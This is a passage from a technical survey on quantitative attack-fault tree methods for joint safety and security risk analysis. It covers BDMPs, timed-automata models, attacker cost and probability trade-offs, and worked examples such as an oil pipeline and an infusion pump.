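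A worst-case analysis assumes that the attacker has whatever information would hurt the defender most. Brown and Cox recommend a version called robust optimisation, in which the defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what is known and then minimises the largest expected loss. In the table, the largest loss is 612,000 deaths if the defender protects only A, 342,000 if the defender protects only B, and 144,000 if the defender splits the budget. Splitting is therefore the robust choice, and the defender can make it without deciding which row is most likely. However, if the attacker knows nothing decisive, splitting causes 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting only B.

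When analysts know a leaf's probability only roughly, they can give it an interval. In a coherent tree, raising a leaf's probability never lowers the top event's, so they can do the usual calculation once with all the lowest values and once with all the highest. If the phone on the road trip fails with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, the trip fails with a probability between 0.23 and 0.368. This method can give the wrong interval in trees with NOT gates, such as the one for the locked door.

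*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) uses fuzzy numbers because statistics on attackers' capabilities are hard to get and quickly go out of date. A fuzzy number gives each possible value a degree of trust between 0 and 1. Suppose one attack step takes 3 hours (trust 1) or 2 hours (trust 0.4), and the next takes 5 hours (trust 1) or 6 hours (trust 0.6). The total can be 8 hours in two ways, as 3 + 5 or 2 + 6. Each combination gets the lowest trust among its parts, so these get 1 and 0.4. The total of 8 hours gets the higher of the two, 1. By the same rule, 7 hours (2 + 5) gets 0.4 and 9 hours (3 + 6) gets 0.6.

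Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. But the values that reach a given level of trust normally form an interval, so a program can use the interval shortcut at each level instead. Dang and colleagues proved that this works with any algorithm that calculates a fault tree's failure probability, even if the tree has shared leaves. The 2024 method for attack trees also handles costs and times, but only on proper trees.

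Using intervals or fuzzy numbers does not correct a false assumption of independence. If each of two identical channels fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, multiplication gives a range of 0.0025 to 0.0225 for losing both. If a shared exploit causes both failures, the correct range is 0.05 to 0.15, which lies entirely above the first. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can conclude only that the probability of losing both is between 0 and 0.15.

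A game models the attacker's choice directly. In 2021 Stoelinga and colleagues set out to model safety and security as a stochastic game, in which the outcome depends on chance and on the choices of an attacker and a defender. For the attacks in the table, suppose the attacker sees the defenses, learns nothing else, and tries to kill as many people as possible instead of merely succeeding. If the defender protects only B, the attacker chooses A, with 300,000 expected deaths. If the defender splits the budget, the attacker chooses B, with 120,000. Splitting is now better even though the attacker has done no research. The analyst needed to know what the attacker wanted, but not the probability that the attacker would choose A or B.

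## Leaves that change state: Boolean logic driven Markov processes

The calculations so far give each leaf a fixed probability and mostly ignore the order of events. But an attacker can't guess a server's password before finding the server, and a backup pump that starts only when the main pump fails has less time to fail than if it ran from the start. Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMPs), which Marc Bouissou and Jean-Louis Bon introduced in 2003, can represent both cases. They are fault trees whose leaves are small random processes. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou's *Beyond attack trees* (2010) reports that EDF, the French electricity company where the idea originated, has used BDMPs to study nuclear plants, substations and data centres.

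### Markov processes and triggers

Take a pump that is either working or failed. While it works, it fails at a rate λ, and while it is down, engineers repair it at a rate μ. A failure rate of λ means that in any very short interval *dt* a working pump fails with probability λ *dt*, however long it has already run. The time to failure then has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ:

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

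This is a Markov process because the pump's future depends only on its present state. If the pump fails after 1,000 hours on average and repairs take 10 hours on average, it is out of service for λ/(λ + μ), or about 1%, of the time in the long run.

In a Boolean logic driven Markov process, a leaf can have two modes, standby and required, and other parts of the tree determine which mode it is in. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (2017) identifies this as the novelty. If all the leaves were independent, the model would be a fault tree with probabilities that change over time. The analyst shows a dependence between parts of the tree with a dashed arrow called a trigger. Suppose a main pump and a backup pump are under an AND gate, with a trigger from the main pump to the backup. The backup stays on standby, where it cannot fail, until the main pump fails. It then becomes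 required and can fail at its own rate.

If nobody repairs either pump and λ*t* is 0.1 over the mission, a static tree with both pumps running from the start gives a probability of (1 − e^−0.1^)² ≈ 0.0091 of losing both. With the trigger, the probability is 1 − 1.1e^−0.1^ ≈ 0.0047, about half as much. Another kind of leaf represents equipment that may fail to respond when needed, such as a valve that doesn't close. It fails with a fixed probability at the moment it becomes required.

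### Attacks as random processes

Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou adapted BDMPs to attacks by renaming the two modes idle and active and defining new leaves:

- An attacker action does nothing while idle. Once active, it succeeds at a rate λ. Success is a state rather than a mode, and the leaf keeps it permanently.
- A timed security event is something that the attack needs but the attacker doesn't control, such as a victim opening an infected email. It also takes a random time, but it can still happen after the leaf has gone back to idle.
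- An instantaneous security event either happens or doesn't, with a fixed probability, at the moment the leaf becomes active.

Suppose an attacker has to get through a plant's firewall and then take over a controller behind it. The two attacker actions are under an AND gate, with a trigger from the firewall to the controller. If they succeed at rates *a* and *b*, the mean time to success is

$$\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}$$

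With *a* = 1/20 per day and *b* = 1/5 per day, this is 25 days. The probability of success by time *t* is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - \frac{b e^{-at} - a e^{-bt}}{b - a}$$

which gives 0.70 for 30 days. Without the trigger it would be 0.77, because the attacker would already be working on the controller before getting through the firewall.

Suppose the firewall also fails at random, once every 80 days on average, and then lets all traffic through for the rest of the attack because nobody repairs it. The analyst puts this failure and the break-in under an OR gate and draws the trigger from that gate. The first stage now ends at a rate of 1/20 + 1/80 = 1/16 per day, so the mean time to success falls to 16 + 5 = 21 days, and the probability of success within 30 days rises to 0.78. In one successful attack out of five, the attacker gets past the firewall because of the random failure.

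Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou's example is an attack on a server that employees reach by telephone. The attacker first finds the server by wardialing (dialling numbers automatically until a modem answers), which takes 28 hours on average. Three lines of attack then start at once: guessing the password by brute force (2.8 hours), tricking someone into revealing it (55 hours), and finding and then exploiting a vulnerability (2.8 hours for each step). The whole attack takes about 30 hours on average. It has a probability of 0.55 of succeeding within the mission time, which their rates imply is one day.

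Brute force straight after wardialing accounts for 49% of the successes, and brute force by an attacker who has found a vulnerability but not yet exploited it accounts for another 23%. Although these total 72%, making the password impossible to guess would, with the same rates, lower the probability of success within a day only from 0.55 to 0.49 and add about three hours to the mean time to success. The effect is small because the attacker is pursuing the other two lines of attack anyway.

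In their first version, detection stopped an attack. *Attack and Defense Modeling with BDMP* (2010), by the same two researchers, made detection and reaction part of the formalism. *Dynamic graphical models for security and safety joint modeling* (Bouissou, Kriaa and Piètre-Cambacédès, 2015) explains that the active mode now has an undetected and a detected version. The defender may notice a step when it starts, while it is under way, when it succeeds, or later. Detection can then make every unfinished step slower, less likely to succeed or impossible, and the attacker stays detected from then on.

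### KB3 and Figaro

Analysts draw BDMPs in KB3, a program that EDF has used since 2000. The doctoral thesis *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (Kriaa, 2016) describes how it works. A knowledge base defines the behaviour of each kind of leaf and gate, and KB3 translates the drawing into a modelling language called Figaro. Two other programs analyse the result. Figseq follows sequences of events from the initial state to the top event and ranks them by probability, but it accepts only exponentially distributed times. Yams runs many random simulations and accepts other distributions.

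Figseq saves time by ignoring events that no longer matter. Suppose any one of ten events makes an OR gate true, and one further event must then follow. Bouissou and colleagues calculate that there are 9,864,100 sequences to the top event if the program keeps tracking all ten events, but only ten if it drops the other nine once one has occurred. Dropping them doesn't change the calculated probability of the top event if events are permanent, as successful attack steps are, but makes it an approximation if engineers can repair components.

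Even so, the largest BDMP that anyone had analysed in this way by 2015 had about 300 leaves. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020) compares several methods on a medium-sized benchmark. Simulation was slow and imprecise because the failures were rare. Methods that follow sequences of events did well but could not handle very large models. Approximations that ignore the order of events could handle the largest models, but their results were pessimistic. Khan, Katoen and Bouissou (2024) published a compositional semantics for BDMPs, which defines the meaning of a model from the meanings of its parts.

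### The pipeline

The best-known joint model of this kind represents a hypothetical pipeline that carries a polluting substance (oil in later work) over hundreds of kilometres. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* introduced the model in 2014, and Kriaa's thesis describes it in detail. Other researchers have since reanalysed it with simulation and attacker costs.

Each pump and valve has a remote telemetry unit (RTU), a small computer that reads nearby pressure and flow sensors over a wireless link. The RTUs report over the mobile phone network to a control centre about a hundred kilometres away. If an RTU's pressure reading differs too much from its neighbour's, the pipe has probably broken, so the RTU raises an alarm and the control centre orders all the RTUs to stop the pumps and close the valves. An RTU can also stop its own pump or close its own valve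 without waiting for the control centre, and signal its neighbours to do the same. Kriaa calls this the reflex action.

Pollution occurs if the pipe breaks and this protection fails, which can happen in three ways:

- **By accident.** The pipe breaks by itself, which happens once every ten years on average, and then a sensor, a communication link, an operator or another part of the protection fails.
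- **By attack.** An attack begins once every three years on average. The attacker gets in through the control centre, an RTU or a communication link, learns how the system works, and disables the protection. The attacker then raises the pumping pressure and suddenly closes a valve. This causes a shock called a water hammer, which breaks the pipe at its weakest point.
- **By both.** The attacker disables the protection but fails to create a water hammer, and gives up. Later the pipe breaks by itself and nothing shuts it down.

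Kriaa calculates a probability of 0.0618 that pollution occurs within a year, but doesn't give a mean time. The table shows the most probable sequence of each kind and the results that Bouissou and colleagues obtained from the same tree with different inputs.

| Most probable sequence | Kriaa | Bouissou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through an RTU, then water hammer | 0.0453 | 0.0131 |
| Attack through an RTU, no water hammer, then accidental break | 0.000727 | 0.000403 |
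| Accidental break, then faulty sensor reading | 0.0000186 | 0.0000198 |
| All sequences together | 0.0618 | about 0.02 |

The attack through an RTU makes up 73% of Kriaa's total. Kriaa gives the mixed sequence a share of 0.117, but dividing its probability by the total gives 0.0118, so the printed figure is about ten times too high.

Bouissou and colleagues' total is a third of Kriaa's because they assumed an attack every five years instead of three, two days to get into an RTU instead of one, and lower chances of success for the later steps. In a revised version of the model, Kriaa found that the most likely attack came through the link between the RTUs and the control centre, with a probability of 0.0289. This was about 10% of the total, which implies a total of about 0.28. In all three versions, attacks are a much greater danger than accidents. But the totals differ by a factor of 14,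 and the revised version implies a different place to defend first.

All these totals depend on the assumed rate at which attacks begin. At one every three years, the probability of at least one attack in a year is about 0.28. Dividing 0.0618 by 0.28 removes this assumption and gives a probability of roughly 0.22 that pollution occurs given an attack.

Bouissou and colleagues found that the reflex action lowers the probability of pollution by 13%, because it gives the attacker one more thing to disable. Kriaa points out that an attacker could also exploit the reflex action. False low readings at a pump would make the pump speed up. False low readings at the next valve would then look like a break in the pipe, so the valve would close and cause the water hammer. The tree has no separate leaf for this attack, so the 13% reduction does not account for it.

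The gates also contain judgements about what an attacker can do. Kriaa compared the BDMP with a model of the same pipeline made with CHASSIS, a method based on diagrams of how the parts of a system interact. In the CHASSIS model, the attacker breaks the pipe first and then blocks the reflex action. The BDMP excludes this order with a priority AND gate, on the assumption that an attack after the break cannot make things worse, although it can if the attacker is quick enough to prevent the shutdown. Kriaa attributes the difference to the two teams rather than to the methods, and warns that two analysts are likely to draw different BDMPs of the same system. Partly for this reason, *A new safety and security risk analysis framework for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Bouissou and Laarouchi, 2019) instead uses a method that generates the sequences from a description of the system.

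### Are attack times exponential?

The main argument for exponential times is practical. They keep the whole model a Markov process, which Figseq requires, and the analyst has to estimate only one number for each step. Some evidence also supports them. *Attack and Defense Modeling with BDMP* cites a 1997 paper by Jonsson and Olovsson, who ran intrusion experiments and found that the times between breaches were roughly exponential while attackers were using standard methods. They expected few successes in the learning phase that came before. But Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou list modelling attackers as random processes among the inherent limits of their approach, and Bouissou and colleagues add that the mean times are hard to estimate.

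The exponential distribution is memoryless, so time already spent on a step does not reduce the expected time remaining. Under this assumption, an attacker who has already spent 100 days on the firewall in the earlier example still needs another 20 on average, as if they had learned nothing and ruled nothing out. This is wrong even for brute force. An attacker who works through a list of passwords at a steady speed and needs 2.8 hours on average will certainly finish within 5.6 hours, but an exponential distribution with the same mean gives a 14% chance that the search is still going on.

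An exponential distribution fits a programmed delay even less well. Kriaa also modelled Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iranian nuclear facilities. On one type of controller, the worm collected data for between 13 days and three months before interfering with the motors. Kriaa models the duration of this step as exponential with a mean of one month. In the model, the wait is therefore shorter than the 13-day minimum about 35% of the time and longer than three months about 5% of the time.

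How much this matters depends on the question. The mean time for the attack on the firewall and controller is 25 days whatever the distributions, because the means of consecutive steps add up. In the pipeline model, getting in and learning the system usually takes days while the mission lasts a year, so the shape of the distribution has little effect on the total. The shape can have a large effect on the probability that an attack succeeds by a deadline. If the firewall always took exactly 20 days and the controller exactly 5, the attack would never succeed within 15 days and would always succeed within 30. With exponential times, the probabilities are 0.39 and 0.70. A defender who wants to know whether finding intruders within 15 days is soon enough could therefore get very different answers from the same two means, depending on the distributions.

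## Time, order and simulation: attack-fault trees as timed automata

Simulation removes the restriction to exponential times. A program simulates the attack thousands of times, drawing a random duration for each step from whatever distribution the analyst chooses, and counts how often the attacker meets the deadline. Yams does this for Boolean logic driven Markov processes. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) does it for attack-fault trees and adds costs and damage, so an analyst can analyze time, money and probability together. Its trees combine the gates of dynamic fault trees, which depend on the order of failures, with attack trees whose steps occur in sequence.

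### Gates that depend on order

AND and OR gates remain, and four gates join them:

- **Sequential AND.** The gate starts its inputs from left to right, each one only after the one before has succeeded. A thief bribes a programmer, who then copies the source code.
- **Priority AND.** All the inputs are active from the start, but the output event occurs only if they happen from left to right. The switch that should bring in a backup generator breaks, and then the main generator does. (In the other order, the switch has already done its job.)
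- **Spare.** A main component has one or more replacements, which come into use one at a time, and the output event occurs when none is left. A car gets a flat tyre, and later the spare wheel goes flat too.
- **Functional dependency.** A trigger event makes several other events happen at once. A power cut disables both the alarm and the cameras.

The sequential AND and the priority AND are easy to confuse, but they can give very different results. In the firewall and controller example, the attack times are exponential, with means of 20 and 5 days. A sequential AND has the same effect as the trigger did, so the probability of success within 30 days is still 0.70. Under a priority AND it is only 0.20, because the controller takes less time on average and is usually compromised first, which is the wrong order.

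### From the tree to the automata

A timed automaton is a diagram of states with one or more clocks, which all run at the same speed. Conditions on the clocks determine when the automaton may move from one state to another, and a move can reset them. In a stochastic timed automaton, the delays and some of the moves are random. Kumar and Stoelinga turn every leaf and gate of the tree into a small stochastic timed automaton. UPPAAL SMC, the simulation version of a program for checking timed automata, then runs them all together.

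André, Lime and colleagues (2019), in *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees*, spell out the exchange of signals for a closely related translation. With random delays added, the attack on the firewall and the controller runs like this:

1. An automaton for the whole tree starts a clock and sends a start signal to the sequential AND gate.
2. The gate starts the firewall leaf and waits.
3. The firewall leaf sets its own clock to zero and stays active for a random time. It then moves to success or failure and signals the result to the gate. If it succeeded, it also passes on its cost.
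4. After a success, the gate starts the controller leaf, which goes through the same states. After a failure, the gate fails as well.
5. When the controller leaf succeeds, the gate adds up the costs and signals success to the automaton for the whole tree, which records the total cost and the total time.

AND and OR gates both start all their inputs, but an AND gate accepts their successes in any order, while an OR gate signals as soon as one succeeds. In this vocabulary, a leaf for a basic failure "succeeds" when the component breaks.

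If a state has a time limit, UPPAAL SMC chooses when to leave it uniformly between the earliest and latest possible times; otherwise the delay is exponentially distributed. The uniform choice suits the brute-force search, which takes up to 5.6 hours, and it would stop the Stuxnet model from ending the worm's 13-day minimum wait early. If the firewall step takes between 10 and 30 days and the controller step between 2 and 8, the averages are still 20 and 5 days. But compared with exponential delays, the probability of success within 15 days falls from 0.39 to about 0.04, and within 30 days it rises from 0.70 to 0.75.

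*Truth or Dare*, Kumar's (2018) doctoral thesis, presents a tool called ATTop that generates the automata automatically from a short text file. The file names the top event, lists each gate with its inputs, and gives each leaf attributes such as a minimum time, a maximum time and a cost.

### Attacker profiles

The work initially covered only attacks. In *Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis via Priced Timed Automata*, Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015) observe that an attack's success depends on the attacker's time, budget, skill and willingness to take risks. They use an attacker profile to add such quantities to the tree. In the 2017 version, a leaf can have a fixed cost, a cost that grows with time, an amount of damage and a probability of success.

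For example, getting through the firewall might cost $500 for tools and $50 for each day of work, and take between 10 and 30 days. An attacker with $1,500 can afford 20 days, which gives an even chance of success. One with $1,000 runs out of money on the tenth day and has no chance, while one with $2,000 is certain to get through. The analyst uses UPPAAL SMC to estimate the probability that the attack succeeds before the total cost exceeds the budget. A skill rating can similarly rule out steps that are too difficult for a given attacker.

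The profile limits what the attacker can do but doesn't make the attacker choose between branches. An OR gate starts all its inputs, so the simulated attacker tries every branch at once. The result is the total probability, which is the rule for accidents, rather than the maximum, which usually applies to attacks. An analyst who wants the attacker to try one branch at a time needs a sequential OR gate, which starts the next option only after the previous one has failed. The analyst has to decide the order in advance. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) describes some timed-automata models of attack-defense trees that give each possible next step a probability that the attacker will pick it.

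### How many runs a simulation needs

Statistical model checking estimates a probability by the share of simulated runs in which the event occurs. If the analyst wants the estimate to be within ε of the true value with a confidence of at least 1 − δ, a standard bound gives a sufficient number of runs:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.01 and a confidence of 95%, this is 18,445 runs. The number doesn't depend on the size of the tree or the probability being estimated, though a large tree makes each run slower. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

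An error of 0.01 is acceptable for an attack that succeeds 70% of the time but too large for a rare hazard. In Kriaa's pipeline model, the most probable purely accidental sequence had a probability of 0.0000186 in a year. There is a 71% chance that this sequence would not occur in any of 18,445 runs, in which case the simulation's estimate would be zero, which is still within 0.01 of the true probability.

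For rare events, the error has to be small relative to the probability *p*. Estimating *p* to within 10% of its value, again with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n \approx \frac{384\,(1-p)}{p}$$

runs. The most probable attack on the pipeline, at 0.0453, needs about 8,100. The accidental sequence needs about 21 million. A computer that simulates a thousand runs a second would finish the attack in eight seconds and the accident in almost six hours, and many safety requirements concern hazards far rarer than this one. Simulation therefore copes least well with the half of the tree that came from safety engineering. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by making rare failures artificially common and correcting for it afterwards, but somebody has to work out which failures to make common.

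Fewer runs are enough if the analyst only needs to know whether a probability exceeds a limit and the true value is far from that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the first 1,000 runs contain 45 successful attacks. If the probability were 0.01, about ten would be expected, so the analyst can stop and conclude that the probability exceeds the limit.

### The pipeline and other cases

Kolb and colleagues list two systems to which researchers have applied these trees, the locked door and the oil pipeline. Kumar and Stoelinga took the pipeline from an earlier Boolean logic driven Markov process model and redrew it with dynamic gates. Their leaves have exponential times, so the case doesn't use the freedom to choose other distributions, but it shows that the formalism can model a system of moderate size. *Truth or Dare* adds more examples from the literature, and *AFMT* extends the trees with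 maintenance, so that operators can compare maintenance policies as well as security measures.

In 2020 Valluripally and colleagues applied a similar translation to a virtual reality classroom for young people with autism. According to the survey *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022), they used UPPAAL SMC to check whether the probability of disruption exceeded a threshold, changed the design if it did, and checked again. A denial-of-service attack combined with unauthorised access led to a loss of information with probability 1. Unauthorised access combined with discovery of a user's location always led to a privacy leak.

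Results of exactly 1 give little information about timing or chance. Two attacks that together always cause the top event form a cut set, which an analyst can find without simulation. The more useful finding was that restricting each user's permissions to what their role required significantly reduced both losses.

### Solving for unknown times and costs

A simulation needs a number for every leaf. An analyst who doesn't know what an attack step costs can try one value after another, but this becomes slow with several unknowns and may miss the values that matter. André and colleagues instead treat the unknowns as parameters. Their program, IMITATOR, follows the possible paths through the automata and collects the conditions under which each path reaches the top event. These conditions are equations and inequalities that together cover every possible value.

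Their first example is an attack on a connected household device. The attacker has to get into the home network, exploit a weakness in the device and run a malicious script. Getting in takes credentials and a connection, either through a wired access point or by breaking the keys of the wireless network. André and colleagues left two values open, the cost *c* of finding a wired access point and the maximum time *m*, in hours, for breaking the keys. IMITATOR returned several sets of conditions, including these:

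- By the wired route, the attack takes 11.5 hours and costs $180 + *c*.
- By the wireless route, it takes between 11.5 and *m* + 1.5 hours and costs $232.

André and colleagues conclude that a smart attacker could take the wired route regardless of time and resources. By their own equations, however, the wired route is cheaper only if *c* is below $52. Above that, an attacker who is short of money but not of time has a reason to break the keys. For a defender, making wired access points harder to find therefore stops being useful against such an attacker once it has pushed *c* past $52.

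The other example is the explosion of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket in September 2016. The tree starts from a pressure vessel in the helium tank. Friction could start a fire if buckles in the vessel's liner trapped liquid oxygen, or if the helium was so cold that solid oxygen formed. André and colleagues added sabotage as an alternative cause. They did not set values for the cost *s* of planting solid oxygen or the damage *b* from a buckled liner, which includes harm to the manufacturer.

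| Route to the explosion | Time (model units) | Cost to an attacker | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckled liner, then sabotage with oxygen | 8 to 13 | $1,700 | 100 + *b* |
| Solid oxygen planted by a saboteur | 6 | *s* | 0 |
| Buckled liner, then trapped oxygen | 3 | 0 | 150 to 150 + *b* |
| Solid oxygen formed by cold helium | 1 to 3 | 0 | 100 |

André and colleagues infer that the explosion was more likely an accident, because sabotage would have been expensive. The analysis doesn't support this. The cost in the second row is *s*, which can be any value from zero up. They take it to be high only because they assume that SpaceX guards its launch site well. The model also has no probabilities, so it can show that each route is possible but not that one is more likely than another. They name probabilities as the next thing to add, with this case in mind.

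IMITATOR took between one and nine seconds to run these analyses with four unknowns. No algorithm can answer every such question for parametric timed automata in general, but a tree has no loops, so the search always ends and gives an exact answer. The 2019 method does not allow shared gates or leaves, so it cannot model even the two pumps on one power supply. A 2021 version added countermeasures.

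### What the automata measure

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg makes two objections to the whole approach. The first is that its inventors describe the gates informally and never define the metrics. The "cost" or "time" of an attack is therefore whatever number the automata produce, and it is hard to judge whether that is the number the analyst wanted. His example is the 2015 model, which arguably calculates only a lower bound on the minimum attack time. He cites an analysis he wrote with Stoelinga, who had helped to invent the model.

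In a small example tree from André and colleagues, an OR gate starts two attack steps. One costs $50 and takes 50 to 100 units of time, and the other costs $30 and takes 30 to 70. A leaf passes on its cost only when it succeeds, so the total is $30 if the cheaper step finishes first. But an attacker who paid for both steps at the start has spent $80. Either figure could reasonably be called the cost of the attack, so an analyst has to study the automata to learn which one the tool reports.

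For the household device, IMITATOR's conditions for the wired route require *m*, the maximum time for breaking the wireless keys, to be at least 11.5 hours, although an attacker on this route breaks no keys. André and colleagues don't explain why. The requirement may be a side effect of the OR gate, which starts both routes together, but the result doesn't show whether it is.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's other objection is that the automata have too many combined states. His own version of the pipeline tree has 50 nodes. If each node became an automaton with only four states, there would be 4^50^ combinations, more than 10^30^, before counting the clocks. Most of them could never occur, but the rest may still be far too many for a program to explore exhaustively.

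This is a serious problem for UPPAAL CORA, which searches for optimal attacks in the 2015 model, and for IMITATOR. It is much less serious for UPPAAL SMC, because a simulation only has to track the current state of each automaton, which for 50 nodes means 50 states and some clocks. Simulation is slow when hazards are rare, because it then needs many runs. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg expects his method to be much faster than the automata but did not time them against each other, because they calculate different things.

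The three versions answer different questions:

| Version | Tool | Includes chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga | UPPAAL CORA | No | The best attacks, ranked by cost, time or another measure |
| Kumar and Stoelinga | UPPAAL SMC | Yes | Estimated probabilities within limits on time and cost |
| André and colleagues | IMITATOR | No | All the times and costs at which the top event can occur |

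The automata are most useful when a question combines several of these quantities. Suppose an operator wants to know how likely an attacker with $1,500 is to cause a spill within a year, when one step takes between two and five days and a backup starts only after the main pump fails. A static tree cannot express this question, and the sequence-following tools for Boolean logic driven Markov processes cannot handle the fixed range of times. An informally defined simulation is better than nothing here, if the analyst first tests it on a few trees small enough to solve by hand. But a static tree with known probabilities and costs can be solved exactly, so such a simulation would only add sampling error and uncertainty about definitions.

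None of the three versions both includes chance and searches for the attacker's best plan. Kolb and colleagues write that attack-fault trees can produce Pareto fronts, such as the likelihood of an attack for each budget, while Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg writes that the 2017 method cannot find them. They disagree mostly about what counts as a front. An analyst can run the simulation at ten budgets and plot ten probabilities, but the simulated attacker always behaves as the tree prescribes. An attacker who skips a costly branch, or waits to see which component fails, might do better at every budget.

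## Weighing failure probability against attacker cost

An attack-fault tree makes it awkward to find the attacker's best plan because some leaves, such as a pump failure, have a probability, while attack steps have a price. An analyst can keep probability and price separate all the way up the tree to avoid guessing how many attackers would pay the price of an attack.

### Two ratings for each cut set

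In *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account* (2015), Steiner and Liggesmeyer analyze the component fault trees that they had earlier extended with attacks. They rate each minimal cut set with a pair (*P*, *L*), where *P* is the probability of its accidental failures and *L* is the likelihood of its attack steps, which can be low, medium or high. The analyst estimates *L* from factors such as the attacker's motivation, the resources needed and how easily an outsider can reach the system.

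They give two reasons for not using probabilities throughout. First, data are scarce because companies rarely disclose successful attacks, for fear of losing their customers' trust. Second, the steps of an attack are not independent. Someone who has just got into a network will most likely try the next step too, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps would be wrong.

| Gate | Probability *P* | Likelihood *L* |
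|---|---|---|
| AND | Product of the inputs | Lowest input |
| OR | Probability that at least one input occurs | Highest input |

The two columns never mix. Each leaf has only one of the two values, and the calculation ignores the missing one.

Their example is an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. The top event, a wrong dose with no alarm, has seven minimal cut sets. Six contain only accidents. The most probable, in which the pump unit sets wrong values, has a probability of 10^−7^, and the other five have probabilities of 10^−13^ or less. The seventh is an attack modelled on a flaw in a real pump. The attacker plugs a cable into the Ethernet port, then logs in through a remote-access service that requires no password. Both steps are rated high, so the top event gets the pair (10^−7^, high). An engineer who looked only at accidents would see the 10^−7^ and miss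 the high-rated attack.

An analyst can rank cut sets that contain only accidents by probability (*P*) and those that contain only attacks by likelihood (*L*). Cut sets that contain both are harder to rank. A set rated (10^−3^, high) is clearly worse than one rated (10^−6^, medium), but (10^−3^, low) and (10^−6^, high) have no natural order. Steiner and Liggesmeyer tell the analyst to sort by one of the two values first, which means deciding in advance whether accidents or attacks matter more. The analyst can also filter, for example by listing every set with *P* above 10^−7^ or *L* of at least medium. The pump example has no mixed cut sets, so it doesn't test either method on them.

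The pair for the top event can mislead, because its two halves may come from different cut sets. Suppose the manufacturer adds a check that blocks the attack unless the check itself fails, which has a probability of 10^−7^. Steiner and Liggesmeyer recommend this kind of change. It greatly improves the attack's cut set, from a high likelihood alone to (10^−7^, high). But the OR rule now includes the new 10^−7^, so the top event's rating worsens from (10^−7^, high) to (2 × 10^−7^, high) even though the pump is safer. The pairs are therefore better for examining cut sets one at a time than for rating the whole system.

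Soltani, Ozceylan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield*, use low, medium and high for failure probabilities as well. A cut set gets the probability of its rarest failure and the effort of its hardest attack step. They object to replacing the ratings with numbers, because the numbers would be guesswork and give a false sense of certainty. Adding the ratings would need arbitrary rules, such as "low plus low is medium".

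Taking the lowest probability and the highest effort is cautious, because several failures together cannot be more probable than the least probable of them, even if they share a cause, and a whole attack cannot take less effort than its hardest step. But a cut set with one failure of medium probability gets the same rating as a cut set with three such failures. This matters for Gridshield, which reduces the charging of electric cars when the local power grid is overloaded. An attacker can jam the receivers in its chargers, and the receivers can also fail by themselves. With four receivers, there are 24 minimal cut sets of jammed or failed receivers if losing two is enough to cause a failure, and 32 if it takes three. The system is safer if it takes three, but looks worse in a table that counts cut sets by rating. Soltani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise analysts to consider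 the sizes of the cut sets too.

### What the attacker knows before acting

Rating cut sets shows how the top event can happen, but not which attack steps an attacker with a given budget should choose. To calculate this, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg assigns a probability to each failure and a cost to each attack step. The result is a Pareto front of the attacker's best trade-offs between cost and the probability of the top event, so nobody has to put a monetary value on probability.

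Earlier work computed Pareto fronts for trees without accidental failures. *Pareto efficient solutions of attack defence trees* examines the trade-off between an attack's cost and its probability, and Fila and Widel (2019) handle several measures at once in trees where the same action appears at several nodes. Adding failures complicates the problem because the attacker may be able to see some of them before acting.

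Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg therefore starts from what he calls a scenario, which has four parts:

- a set of failures;
- a set of attack steps;
- the structure function *φ*;
- for each attack step *a*, a set *Q~a~* of the failures whose outcome the attacker knows when deciding whether to do *a*.

The sets *Q~a~* must be nested, because an attacker deciding on a step still knows everything they knew at earlier decisions. Each failure *f* has a probability *π~f~*, and each attack step *a* has a cost *γ~a~*.

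A strategy specifies, for every attack step, whether the attacker performs it given each outcome they might observe. Its probability of success is the probability that *φ* is true when failures occur at random and the attacker follows the strategy. Its cost is random because the strategy can lead to different attacks depending on what fails. The analyst can use the maximum cost for an attacker who makes one attempt on a fixed budget, or the expected cost for an attacker who targets many similar systems and cares about the average.

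His example is the system with two components that illustrated how an attacker can wait for a failure:

$$\varphi = (f_1 \land a_1) \lor (f_2 \land a_2)$$

If each failure has probability 0.5 and each attack step costs 10, the blind attacker's options, written as (probability, cost), are (0, 0), (0.5, 10) and (0.75, 20). An attacker who first sees whether each component has failed has four possible observations and four possible responses to each, which gives 4^4^ = 256 strategies. The best of these is to attack one failed component, if there is one.

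The attacker might also see only one component. For each case, the table gives the cheapest way to reach a failure probability of 0.75, the highest possible. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg works out the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the same definitions.

| What the attacker sees first | Maximum cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Whether the first component has failed | 10 | 10 |
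| Whether each component has failed | 10 | 7.5 |

In the middle row, the attacker attacks the first component if it has failed and otherwise tries the second, which works half the time. Seeing the state of one component is enough to halve the maximum cost. Seeing both only saves the attacker from spending 10 when neither has failed. An attacker with a budget of 10 can therefore still succeed with probability 0.75 if the defender hides the state of one component, so the defender would have to hide both to lower that probability.

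When cost is measured as an expected value, the attacker can also choose between plans at random. For example, an attacker who uses the best plan on half of all targets and ignores the rest succeeds with probability 0.375 at an average cost of 3.75. (The paper misprints the cost of such mixtures as a tenth of the correct figure.) Mixing doesn't help an attacker concerned with maximum cost, who must still have 10 available.

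### Solving the tree from the bottom up

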